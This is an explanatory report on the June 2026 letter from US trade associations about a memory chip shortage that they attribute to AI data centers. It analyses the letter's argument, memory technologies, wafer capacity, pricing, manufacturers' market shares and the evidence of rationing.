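# The June 2026 US industry letter on the AI-driven memory chip shortage

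## The June 2026 letter and the memory chips it concerns

On June 3, 2026, nine US trade associations wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a shortage of memory chips, which store data in computers, phones, cars and network equipment. The associations attributed the shortage to the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence. They feared that American households would soon face large and lasting price increases, and that the shortage would disrupt supply chains that much of US industry depends on.

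The June letter is short, with three paragraphs of complaint, a list of seven requests and a closing offer to discuss solutions. NCTA (2026), the first signatory, published the full text. Its accompanying press release, *Cross-Sector Trade Association Memory Chip Letter to Treasury and Commerce*, describes the group as a cross-sector coalition, and the signatories do come from several sectors.

Four of the coalition's members come from broadband and telecommunications. NCTA – The Internet & Television Association represents cable operators, including Comcast and Charter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NCTA* (2026). ACA Connects represents smaller cable and broadband companies, and NTCA – The Rural Broadband Association represents those serving rural areas. The Telecommunications Industry Association represents companies that make and supply network equipment. AdvaMed and the Medical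 Device Manufacturers Association represent medical technology companies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation signed for carmakers, and the Retail Industry Leaders Association and the National Retail Federation signed for retailers.

The nine signatories represent companies that buy memory, or that buy and sell products containing it. None is a trade body for chipmakers, cloud companies or AI developers. The member companies know first-hand what the shortage costs them, and they have an interest in cheaper chips. Computer and phone makers are also large buyers of memory, but they have no association of their own among the signatories. The closest group represented is the retailers that sell their products.

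Tom's Hardware's *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* called the June letter the first coordinated push by several industries for federal intervention in the memory market. The two departments and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Automakers, Retailers Warn Memory-Chip Shortage Is Impacting Prices* (2026). Four weeks later, SEMI's letter on behalf of the chip manufacturing supply chain, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), warned against interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions.

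Fierce Network's *Broadband groups warn White House memory prices could upend supply chain* pointed out that President Trump had championed AI throughout his second term and had called on Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes US chip manufacturing. This probably explains some of the tone of the coalition's letter to his administration. Before asking for anything, the associations praised AI as a source of "generational technological advances" and presented their own members as contributors to the administration's investment agenda.

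### The argument

The coalition's case comes down to four premises, each resting on the one before:

1. AI data centers take an enormous share of the available memory chip capacity.
2. As a result, memory prices have surged and less memory reaches manufacturers and consumer-facing industries.
3. The high prices and short supply harm other industries and households.
4. The government should therefore act.

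The coalition's word "enormous" could mean several things. AI's share of memory capacity depends on whether capacity is measured in silicon wafers, bits of storage or dollars of sales, because the memory beside an AI processor takes more silicon per bit than ordinary memory does. The share also depends on whether the count covers only AI data centers or all data centers. Cloud companies also use servers full of memory to run email, video and corporate databases, and did so long before the AI boom.

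The premise about prices and supply attributes both the price surge and the reduced supply to AI. The surge is easy to establish, but AI's share of it is harder to determine because other changes happened in the same period. Broadband Breakfast listed semiconductor tariffs among the reasons for the 2025 increases, and manufacturers were cutting production of an older generation of chips in favor of a newer one. "Reduced supply" could mean that carmakers and router makers receive fewer chips than they used to, or only that they receive fewer than they want at a price they are willing to pay. The difference matters because a factory that cannot get parts has to stop its line, while one that can get them at three times the price can decide whether to keep producing.

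The coalition was more specific about harm. It cited higher prices for consumer electronics and information technology products, and significantly higher costs for building, maintaining and upgrading internet and telecommunications infrastructure. It also cited risks to the production and availability of cars, medical devices and other manufactured goods, and delays and disruption to deliveries by federal contractors, especially small businesses. The coalition listed all of these among effects that had "already begun to show themselves", but for cars and medical devices it claimed only risks. Its claims about current cost increases therefore need different evidence from its warnings about production.

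The letter's argument depends most on the step from harm to government action, which is also the step it supports least. High prices hurt buyers, but they also give chipmakers the money and the motive to build more factories, which is how a shortage normally ends. The case for government action therefore also requires that the market will respond too slowly or leave some buyers out, and that officials have some tool that would do better. The coalition offered one consideration of this kind, which was that the problem had arisen despite major US investments in chip manufacturing meant to prevent it. That observation can support either side. Perhaps the earlier effort was too small or neglected memory, which would be a reason to do more. Or perhaps factory subsidies take too many years to do much about a sudden shortage, in which case more of them would not help the coalition's members soon.

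### What the coalition asked for, and what it left out

The coalition urged the administration to work with memory chipmakers and chip buyers, and to consider measures that would:

1. support faster and larger expansion of memory chipmaking in the United States and allied jurisdictions;
2. use the administration's trade and investment deals, in which partners commit to cooperate on supply chains and to invest in critical US industries;
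3. ensure that memory capacity adequately serves all segments of the market, including consumer-facing and manufacturing industries;
4. examine whether the CHIPS Act and similar programs can advance these aims;
5. ease constraints on alternative sourcing and product redesign, for instance through faster validation and approval of regulated products;
6. identify and eliminate regulatory barriers to the growth of memory capacity at home and abroad;
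7. closely track conditions in the memory market, including supply and demand.

The June letter contains no figures, such as AI's share of memory, chip prices, or the number of delayed cars or postponed network upgrades. A reader of the letter alone therefore cannot judge how large the problem is. NCTA had some figures available, having published a blog post on the shortage seven weeks earlier. Broadband Breakfast reported from that post that memory made up 20% of the cost of manufacturing a router, up from 3% a year before. According to the same post, the price of DDR4, a kind of memory common in routers, had risen by 700 to 800%. These figures may have been left out because the letter had to suit nine associations, and the cost of a router matters little to a maker of insulin pumps.

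The associations also did not ask for the most forceful remedies, such as price controls or limits on data center construction or on the memory that data centers may buy. They did not ask for access to Chinese chips either. The places they named for new capacity were the United States and its allies, and they mentioned alternative sourcing without saying from whom. They named no chipmaker or AI company, set no deadline and requested no sum of money.

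The coalition came closest to asking for a share of existing chips when it requested that capacity adequately serve all segments of the market. Fierce Network took this to mean a more even distribution of existing memory capacity. That is a natural reading, but the coalition didn't specify who would distribute the capacity or how. The wording would fit either encouraging chipmakers to reserve some output for carmakers or a government order.

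The coalition also wrote of "memory chips" throughout without saying which kinds, which makes its argument harder to check. The phrase covers products that work differently, go into different machines and sell at very different prices.

### DRAM, HBM and NAND flash

DRAM, or dynamic random access memory, is a device's fast working memory. When someone opens a document, the processor copies it from storage into DRAM and works on it there. The chip holds each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the device has to keep refreshing it, and the contents are lost when the power goes off. DRAM became cheaper for most of its history. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the recent price rise as a reversal of that trend.

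DRAM comes in generations and variants that are not freely interchangeable. The two generations now in wide use are DDR4 and the newer DDR5. They run at different voltages and need different circuitry in the processor, so a product designed around DDR4 will generally not work with DDR5 unless engineers redesign it. Phones and many cars use LPDDR, a low-power version with its own generations. Routers, Wi-Fi gateways and cable modems rely heavily on DDR4 and similar chips, which is one reason the broadband associations became alarmed early.

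High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is also DRAM, but packaged differently. Manufacturers stack DRAM chips on top of one another, connect them with thousands of vertical wires that run through the silicon, and place the stack right beside an AI processor. A stack of HBM4, the latest generation, transfers 2,048 bits of data at a time, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module in a desktop computer. Without this wide connection, AI processors would spend much of their time waiting for data, because they calculate so fast. All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM, including the kinds in laptops, phones, cars and ordinary servers.

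NAND flash stores data by trapping electric charge behind an insulating layer, where the charge stays for years without power. It holds the photographs on a phone, the files on a laptop's solid-state drive and the software that a router loads when it starts. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit, so nearly every device uses both.

The coalition's members buy conventional DRAM and NAND flash, or products that contain them, and have little use for HBM. The servers that house AI processors use conventional DRAM and solid-state drives as well as HBM, and TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that newer server designs, which have more general-purpose processors for each AI processor, are raising demand for DDR5 and LPDDR5 along with HBM. AI companies therefore compete with carmakers and router makers for some of the same chips and, by buying HBM, for the silicon that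 manufacturers use to make those chips.

### Wafers and fabs

That silicon comes as wafers, thin discs that measure 300 millimeters across in modern memory factories. The machines in a chip factory, called a fab, spend months building up hundreds of copies of the same chip on each wafer, layer by layer. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer apart. The number of wafers a fab can process each month limits how much it can produce.

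A memory maker can increase its bit output, the total storage capacity of all the chips it makes, by processing more wafers or fitting more bits on each. Both take time. Processing more wafers eventually requires more fabs. Fitting more bits on each wafer requires a finer manufacturing process, which is introduced step by step and interrupts production while engineers convert the machines. Chey Tae-won, who chairs the parent company of the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, estimated that shortages could last until 2030 because factories take several years to build, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail.

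A maker can change its mix of chips sooner. A line that makes DRAM for laptops can, with some conversion, make DRAM for HBM stacks. SEMI described makers moving wafer capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and a wafer used for HBM is no longer available for ordinary DRAM.

### Contract prices and spot prices

Reports of memory prices often seem to contradict one another, usually because memory has two kinds of price, contract and spot. Large buyers such as computer brands and cloud companies negotiate the contract price directly with the makers. They customarily commit to a year's supply and revisit the price every quarter, according to Wccftech's *Memory suppliers are taking zero chances on losing in a DRAM contract*. The spot price is what a buyer pays on the open market for immediate delivery, often to a trader or to a module maker, a firm that buys chips and mounts them on circuit boards.

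Much less memory is traded on the spot market, so its prices are more volatile. In one week of November 2025, the average spot price of a common DDR4 chip rose by 7.1%, from $11.07 to $11.86. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm whose price data the industry follows closely, noted that sellers were holding back and trading volume was low. A price rise on so few trades reflects traders' expectations more than what carmakers pay.

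The two prices can move in opposite directions. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Mar. 2026* (2026), spot prices fell because weak retail demand had left module makers with growing stocks. But contract prices kept rising, because manufacturers gave priority to the large brands they supply directly, and those brands wanted more than they could get. Anyone who looked only at spot prices that month might have wrongly concluded that the shortage was easing. Some computer brands were buying expensive stock from module makers to fill the gap. Others were negotiating agreements that might require payment in advance to secure a future allocation, meaning a buyer's share of limited supply.

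Long-term agreements, which reserve supply for a buyer over several years, have since become more common among large buyers. According to TrendForce's figures for the third quarter of 2026, reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), price ceilings in these agreements now cover nearly half of the volume buyers purchase. North American cloud companies were among those that closed multi-year deals. A small firm that buys through a distributor has no such protection, and even the contract price may be a poor guide to what it pays.

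### Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron

Three companies are the sellers in most of these negotiations. According to TrendForce figures reported by Evertiq, Samsung earned 37.8% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%. Together they earned 87% of the quarter's total, which was more than $192 billion. Tom's Hardware put their share of production at over 95%, which no longer matches the revenue figures.

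These are shares of revenue, and a company can gain revenue without making more chips. SK Hynix came close to doing this when its share rose from roughly 25% to 28.7% within the quarter. TrendForce said SK Hynix's average selling price grew the most of the three because it sharply raised prices on products for cloud customers.

The memory market used to have more manufacturers. It has long alternated between booms, when everyone builds fabs, and busts, when prices collapse, and the busts removed competitors. Qimonda of Germany became insolvent in 2009, as did Elpida of Japan in 2012, after which Micron bought it. This history makes the remaining manufacturers wary when customers ask them to expand.

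Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, together collect two thirds of all DRAM revenue. Micron is the only one of the three headquartered in the United States, and the US government has committed billions of dollars in subsidies to memory production, some of it to Micron. The coalition was asking two American cabinet secretaries to influence a market in which most of the sellers answer to shareholders and officials in other countries. This helps explain why its requests involve trade deals and allied jurisdictions.

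The same three companies are also prominent in NAND flash, but they hold a smaller share of that market. Samsung led with 29.3% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory price service. Shares calculated from its revenue figures are about 18% for SK Hynix and 15% for Micron.

The smaller Taiwanese DRAM makers Nanya, Winbond and PSMC matter more to the coalition than their size suggests, because they specialize in chips made with older processes and are filling gaps that the big three leave as they move to newer ones. Nanya, the largest of these Taiwanese firms, has only about 2% of DRAM revenue. All three firms' revenue grew much faster than the market in the third quarter, with Nanya's up 60%.

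The fourth-largest DRAM maker is the Chinese company ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). It had 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, up from 5% a year earlier but down one point from the second quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). Counterpoint thinks the share could fall further as Samsung and SK Hynix sell more HBM4.

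## How AI data centers reduce the memory left for other buyers

The coalition's first premise is that AI data centers take an enormous share of memory capacity through their purchases of conventional DRAM and NAND flash as well as HBM.

### Why AI systems need so much memory

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The processor has to read those weights again to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. In the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model whose design is public, the weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An ordinary DDR5 module delivers about 51 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights from one module would take nearly three seconds per token. Four stacks of HBM4 can hold the whole model. At the speed that Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) give for its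 HBM4, reading the weights from those stacks would take about a hundredth of a second. A server can read from a dozen DDR5 modules at once, but the four HBM4 stacks would still be nearly 20 times as fast.

The processor also stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, so it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. This store is called the KV cache. In the same Llama model, it takes about a third of a megabyte per token, so a conversation as long as a full-length book (128,000 tokens) needs about 42 gigabytes. Each conversation needs its own cache, even when many users share one copy of the weights. Newer models store context more compactly, but people also give them much longer tasks.

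Memory demand depends on how much people use AI as well as on how many models companies train. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) attributes the growth in memory demand to a shift from training towards AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The market research firm IDC found in *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) that running models at scale takes as much memory as training them, although many people had expected it to take less.

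HBM holds the weights and the conversations in active use, but much of an agent's work, such as searching a database or running a program, is done on general-purpose processors with conventional DRAM. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), from March, attribute strong demand for traditional servers partly to such work and partly to companies replacing old machines. Micron was also sampling modules of low-power DRAM, the type used in phones, that allow two terabytes of memory per server processor, enough for about 170 flagship phones with 12 gigabytes each. Operators move some idle conversations onto solid-state drives, which adds to demand for NAND flash.

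Sales of these products were growing quickly before the shortage became acute. In the fiscal year that ended in August 2025, Micron's combined revenue from HBM, high-capacity server modules and low-power server DRAM reached $10 billion, more than five times the previous year's, according to its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

### Why HBM takes more silicon

To make the vertical wires in an HBM stack, manufacturers etch tiny holes into each DRAM chip while it is still on the wafer and fill them with metal. They then grind the wafer until it is thinner than a sheet of paper. They stack the chips on a base chip that exchanges data with the processor, and bond the layers so that the metal connections line up. The HBM4 that Micron now ships in volume has 12 DRAM chips in each stack.

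In high-bandwidth memory, the vertical connections and the circuitry for the wide data path take up area that could otherwise hold memory cells, so fewer bits fit on a wafer. Manufacturers also have to discard more of what they make, because every layer adds another chance of a fault, and a fault that appears after bonding can ruin the good chips along with the bad one. If each layer succeeded 99% of the time and one failure spoiled the stack, about 11% of 12-layer stacks and 15% of 16-layer stacks would fail. The real rates are trade secrets, but the added risk from each layer makes taller stacks harder to produce economically.

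Chipmakers express the combined effect as a trade ratio, the wafer capacity needed per bit of HBM compared with ordinary DRAM. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) put the ratio at about three to one for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, compared with DDR5 made on the same generation of manufacturing process. Micron said this ratio held across the industry and expected a higher one for HBM4 because of its greater performance and more complex packaging.

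Figures for HBM4 are less exact. Micron expected a ratio above three and moving towards four, according to *MU (2025 - Q3)*, Dafinchi's summary of the company's June 2025 earnings call. In May 2026, Otto (2026) reported in *Micron* that the company's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, still said only that the ratio was "more than three times" and rising with each generation. Three to one is therefore a cautious figure for HBM in 2026.

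Nvidia's Rubin processor carries eight HBM4 stacks of 36 gigabytes, or 288 gigabytes in all. At three to one, those stacks use as much wafer capacity as 864 gigabytes of conventional DRAM. Micron puts the DRAM in an average car at about 16 gigabytes, so the memory for one AI processor takes the silicon of the memory for 54 cars. (Carmakers often use chips from older processes, which fit fewer bits on a wafer, so the real number of cars would be lower.)

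### Two worked examples

Suppose memory makers process 100 wafers a month, all for conventional DRAM, and each wafer yields one unit of bits. If they move 20 of those wafers to HBM, which yields a third as many bits per wafer, conventional output falls 20%, to 80 units. The 20 HBM wafers yield 6.7 units, so total output falls about 13%, to 86.7 units, even though the fabs process as many wafers as before.

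If the AI companies had bought the same 6.7 units as conventional DRAM, other buyers would have lost 6.7% of their supply. Because they bought HBM instead, the loss was three times as large. If the trade ratio rose to four to one, makers would need almost 27 wafers to produce the same amount of HBM, and other buyers would lose almost 27%. A rising trade ratio therefore reduces the supply of conventional DRAM even if AI companies order no more bits.

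In reality, output is growing. SEMI projected that memory makers' total bit output would rise by 19% a year. Other buyers get more memory only if the data centers' share rises slowly enough. In the second example, data centers start with half of all bits. Over one year, total output grows by 19% and the data centers' share rises to 65%.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All memory | 100 | 119 | +19% |
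| Data centers | 50 | 77.4 | +55% |
| All other buyers | 50 | 41.7 | −17% |

Other buyers get about 17% less memory even in a year when total output grows at a healthy rate. The chipmakers can therefore accurately cite record output while the coalition accurately cites reduced supply. The annual supply left for other buyers would go from growing to shrinking once the data-center share passed 58%.

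### How large the data-center share is

CSIS reports that, by some estimates it does not identify, data centers will consume between 50 and 70% of all memory chips produced in 2026. Another CSIS article, *AI Has a Memory Problem*, gives only the upper figure, roughly 70% of worldwide memory output. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers will consume 70 percent of memory chips made in 2026* gives the same figure and attributes it to "the latest report". The Tom's Hardware article does not specify whether the figure covers DRAM alone or also NAND flash, and it does not give the share for earlier years, so the 70% figure is hard to check.

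The lower end is easier to trace. In March 2026, Micron said that data centers would for the first time account for more than 50% of the industry's demand for both DRAM and NAND flash in 2026, measured in bits. Its figure includes traditional servers as well as AI servers. Micron has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but it also sees orders from every part of the market.

TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) relays a much lower estimate from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. The newspaper estimated that AI would need about 3 exabytes (3 billion gigabytes) of high-speed memory in 2026, or 7.5% of the global DRAM capacity of 40 exabytes. But high-speed memory takes up more wafer capacity per bit than standard DRAM. The newspaper put the ratio at four to one for HBM and 1.7 to one for GDDR7, a fast type of DRAM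 used with graphics processors, which raised AI's share of wafer capacity to nearly 20%.

This estimate is compatible with the higher ones because it leaves out most of what data centers buy. Commercial Times treated DDR5 for servers as one of the products whose supply AI was reducing, whereas Micron counted it as data-center demand. The estimate is also rough. Its 3 exabytes include room for checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training), which companies normally keep on drives.

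According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, equivalent to about 40% of global output. That figure is the most OpenAI might eventually take, and adding it to the other estimates would count some of the same memory twice.

The coalition is therefore right if "enormous" means that data centers take more than half of all memory. The evidence is weaker for AI alone, because none of these sources separates the conventional DRAM in AI servers from the DRAM in servers that handle email or payroll. AI's share is probably well above the 20% in the Commercial Times estimate, since AI servers and the agents that run on them also use a lot of DDR5, but it must be below the total for all data centers.

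The range from 50 to 70% is also too wide to show how much memory other buyers have lost. Suppose the data-center share was 45% in 2025 and total output grows by 22% in 2026, in line with the "low-20s" growth that Micron forecast for DRAM. Other buyers would then get 11% more memory than in 2025 if the share reaches 50%, but 33% less if it reaches 70%.

Micron's shipments are more direct evidence. Its phone and PC unit shipped fewer bits in the autumn of 2025 than in the preceding quarter, and fewer still that winter. Its car and embedded-device unit shipped more in the autumn but less in the winter. Sales to phone and PC makers often slow after the holidays, which may explain part of the decline. It does not explain the summer of 2026, when the phone and PC unit was the only part of Micron to ship less memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.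 Some customers may have cut their orders because of the price, but these buyers were still receiving less memory from Micron while its total output grew.

Data center operators have also received less memory than they want. Micron said a shortage of DRAM and NAND flash was holding back both AI and traditional servers. In August, TrendForce (2026) suggested that cloud companies might put less memory in each AI system, to save money or spread a limited allocation across more systems.

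### Other causes of the shortage

AI demand is probably the main cause of the shortage, because it grew much faster than even the largest buyers had planned. Deloitte expects hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centers, such as Amazon and Microsoft) to spend more than $1 trillion on capital projects in 2026, over twice what they planned in January. Memory makers could not have built new factories in that time. But they also had less spare capacity than they might have had, for reasons that predate the surge.

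In 2023 there was a glut of memory chips. Demand for phones and computers had fallen after the pandemic, customers had too much memory in stock, and makers were selling at a loss. Micron cut its spending on equipment and moved machines from older production lines to newer ones instead of buying more. In March 2024 Micron expected to end the fiscal year with wafer capacity more than 10% below its 2022 peak, in both DRAM and NAND flash. It said such reductions were happening across the industry, credited supply cuts with the recovery in prices, and promised to keep limiting its investment. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, wrote that the later shortage was in some ways a classic reversal after that glut.

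The newer lines fit more bits on each wafer, so a 10% cut in wafers reduces the number of bits by less than 10%. By 2026, however, Micron reported that each new process was bringing a smaller gain than the one before. It also lacked space in cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chipmaking machines stand. Some manufacturers were converting cleanroom space from NAND flash to DRAM, so demand for DRAM was limiting growth in the supply of NAND flash as well. The cuts of 2023 mattered most at this stage, because the cleanrooms that manufacturers decided not to build then would have been useful by 2026.

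The retirement of older DRAM was a separate problem that mainly affected some of the coalition's members. In June 2025 Micron was phasing out DDR4 and its low-power equivalent, LPDDR4. It was rationing supply and expected shortages to grow over the next two or three quarters, according to MarketBeat (2025). Memory makers retire old generations in every decade, and they would have retired DDR4 even without AI. But the timing was bad for companies that still depended on it, because the wafers freed by the phase-out could go to HBM and server memory, which AI companies were eager to buy. Micron later partly reversed course. In December 2025 it reported strong demand for both older types from carmakers and industrial customers, and said it was investing in long-term supply from its Virginia fab.

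IDC and SEMI disagree about whether memory makers are still limiting supply. IDC wrote in June 2026 that the large manufacturers were practicing "deliberate capacity discipline" and letting prices reflect scarcity instead of rushing to fill every wafer. A week later, SEMI, which represents the manufacturers, said they were using their existing fabs to the maximum and expanding as quickly as possible.

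The spending figures currently fit SEMI's account better than IDC's. Micron planned capital spending of at most $8 billion in fiscal 2024. Its projection for fiscal 2026 rose in three steps from $18 billion to about $27 billion, according to Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 earnings summary*. Deloitte expects that the three largest makers may increase their combined capital spending by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027. IDC's description better fits the years just after the glut. It may still apply to which products makers choose, since they can run every fab at full capacity while favoring HBM.

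Memory makers' reasons for diverting supply to AI have become more complicated. In February 2026, IEEE Spectrum's *How and When the Memory Chip Shortage Will End* attributed the shift to the demand for AI memory and the profit it brought. But conventional DRAM prices then rose so much that AI memory lost its profit advantage, at least at Micron. By the summer, Micron's phone and PC unit had an operating margin of 88%, compared with 76% for its cloud unit, according to Tom's Hardware. If makers considered only current margins, they would be moving wafers back to memory for phones and laptops.

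They have not done so partly because AI companies had already reserved the supply. By December 2025, Micron had fixed the price and volume of all its HBM for 2026. HBM prices are now catching up, and Micron expects HBM demand to grow faster than conventional DRAM demand through 2028, according to *美光电话会*, 鲍's report on the company's September 2026 earnings call. The conditions that might have shifted wafers back to other buyers may therefore be temporary.

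Buyers other than data centers also need more memory. Many people replaced their PCs in 2025 because Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10. According to Micron, the share of flagship phones with at least 12 gigabytes of DRAM rose from under 20% to nearly 80% within a year. Phone makers add memory partly to run AI models on the device, so some of this demand also comes from AI, but not from data centers.

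Hoarding is harder to establish. In a shortage, companies have good reason to buy early, or to place the same order with several suppliers and cancel what they do not need, which makes demand look larger than it is. Some of Micron's customers bought early in 2025 because of tariffs, but Dafinchi records that Micron considered the effect modest and its customers' stocks generally healthy. The makers are not stockpiling chips either. In March 2026 Micron held less than 120 days' worth of DRAM, compared with 160 days' worth of all its products two years earlier.

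There is much better evidence for advance reservation. The largest AI hardware companies say they have secured memory as far ahead as 2028, according to IEEE Spectrum. These buyers may well need every chip, which makes this different from hoarding, but it leaves less for companies that cannot commit so early. 鲍 reported that by the end of September 2026 Micron had signed 26 multi-year agreements under which customers must pay whether or not they take the chips, and had obtained financial commitments of $32 billion, mostly cash deposits. Such terms make inflated orders less likely. Customers had already claimed more than 75% of Micron's output for 2027, and most of its negotiations were about 2028.

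## How far prices rose and what "shortage" means

The coalition's second premise is that prices have surged and supply to other industries has shrunk. Both claims describe a shortage, but people use that word for three different situations, each of which needs its own evidence.

Sometimes "shortage" just means that buyers can get the chips but pay much more than before. Contract price records are enough to show this.

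"Shortage" can also mean rationing, when buyers who accept the going price still cannot get all they want. Economists usually reserve the word for this case. Unfilled orders, notices from makers that they are cutting allocations, or a spot price far above the contract price would be evidence of rationing. The spot price matters because buyers would not pay a trader twice the maker's price for chips the maker was willing to supply.

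Finally, "shortage" can mean that buyers receive fewer bits than the year before. Only shipment figures can show this, because prices also rise when supply grows more slowly than demand.

### The price record

The surge began in the third quarter of 2025, when contract prices for conventional DRAM rose significantly and makers ended the quarter with almost no inventory left, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). Prices rose another 45 to 50% in the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce figures reported in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), published two days before the June letter, reports that prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and forecasts a further rise of about 60% in the second. The figures for the second half of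 2026 come from a TrendForce table in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | Status | Price level (Q3 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | about +10% | inferred | 100 |
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | recorded | 145–150 |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | recorded | 280–297 |
| Q2 2026 (June letter) | +58–63% | forecast | 442–484 |
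| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | estimate | 500–571 |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | forecast | 550–657 |

The last column multiplies the low ends of the ranges together, then the high ends. The first row is a rough inference. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts the rise in server DRAM prices over the second half of 2025 at 64%. If server DRAM prices rose as fast as other conventional DRAM prices in the fourth quarter, they rose about 10% in the third.

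Later figures fit the forecast for the second quarter of 2026. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that DRAM revenue rose 59.5% while shipments grew only modestly, so nearly all of the increase must have come from prices. When the coalition wrote its letter, large buyers were therefore paying four to five times as much for conventional DRAM as they had three quarters earlier. Prices have since risen a further 24 to 36%.

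Prices rose faster in this surge than in any earlier one. The steepest quarterly increases in the past were around 35%, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. Prices rose by more than that in three consecutive quarters, and in the first quarter of 2026 the increase was almost three times as large. But DRAM was still far cheaper than in the mid-1990s, when a gigabyte cost tens of thousands of dollars, compared with about $30 on the spot market in late November 2026.

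That $30 is for DDR5, and older memory now costs more per bit. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip sold for $42.71 on November 27, or $5.34 per gigabit (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*). TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. Spot and contract prices are not strictly comparable, but a router maker that has to buy DDR4 from a trader pays about as much per bit as an AI company pays for HBM.

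### How a small gap can multiply prices

The gap between supply and demand is surprisingly small for such a large price increase. TrendForce's July report, *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026), estimates that DRAM supply will fall 1 to 2% short of demand in 2026.

A small gap is to be expected once prices have risen far enough to drive many buyers away. Suppose buyers want 115 units of memory at the old price and makers can supply 100. Suppose also that each doubling of the price reduces purchases by only 7%, because a data center or a laptop is useless without memory. One doubling reduces demand to about 107 units and a second reduces it to about 100, so the gap almost disappears once the price has quadrupled.

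The buyers who drop out are those least able to pay higher prices. In late 2025, TrendForce observed that cloud companies were relatively flexible about cost, which forced other buyers to raise their offers. By July 2026, PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

### Which buyers the makers rationed

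The clearest signs of rationing date from early 2026. Cloud companies, server makers and PC makers all faced gaps in their DRAM supply, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). Around the same time, a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module cost $820 to $950 on contract and $2,200 to $2,500 on the spot market, according to GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026). Companies that paid the spot price presumably could not get enough at the contract price. Few buyers use the spot market, though, so the price difference is poor evidence of how many companies memory makers were turning away.

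By June, memory makers were using their additional output for high-capacity server modules first, which limited what PC and phone makers could buy. TrendForce noted in July that memory makers were still delivering the volumes they had agreed with PC makers and module makers for 2026. Those volumes may have been less than the buyers now wanted.

Phone makers were soon struggling with high prices and weak sales, rather than rationing by chip makers. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) puts buyers' average inventory at 12 to 14 weeks and describes them as less eager to settle on a price.

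In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for the next two to three quarters. This cannot refer to those makers' total output, because TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. TrendForce also estimates that HBM and RDIMMs, the standard server modules, will take 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026. If makers spared those products, all other buyers would lose about 60% of their memory under a 30% cut in total supply, and a 50% cut would exceed the amount they receive.

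The cut must therefore apply to a narrower group, most likely the module makers. A month earlier, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) cited Gerry Chen, general manager of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, on notices that module makers had recently received. Module makers' customers include people who upgrade their own PCs and small manufacturers that buy through distributors. If this reading is right, the cuts threaten a small maker of network equipment much more than a large PC brand with a supply agreement. Chen is well placed to know about such notices, but Team Group also holds memory inventory, which is worth more when customers expect a shortage.

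Han also reported that the shortage was getting worse while price growth slowed sharply. Both can happen at once when long-term agreements cap prices. A maker then cannot keep raising its price until demand falls to match supply, so it has to choose which customers to supply. The smaller price increases of late 2026 are therefore weak evidence that memory has become easier to get.

### Whether supply fell

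Total supply has not fallen. TrendForce reported that DRAM shipments grew in both the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Supply has fallen only for particular groups, such as the phone and PC makers to which Micron shipped less.

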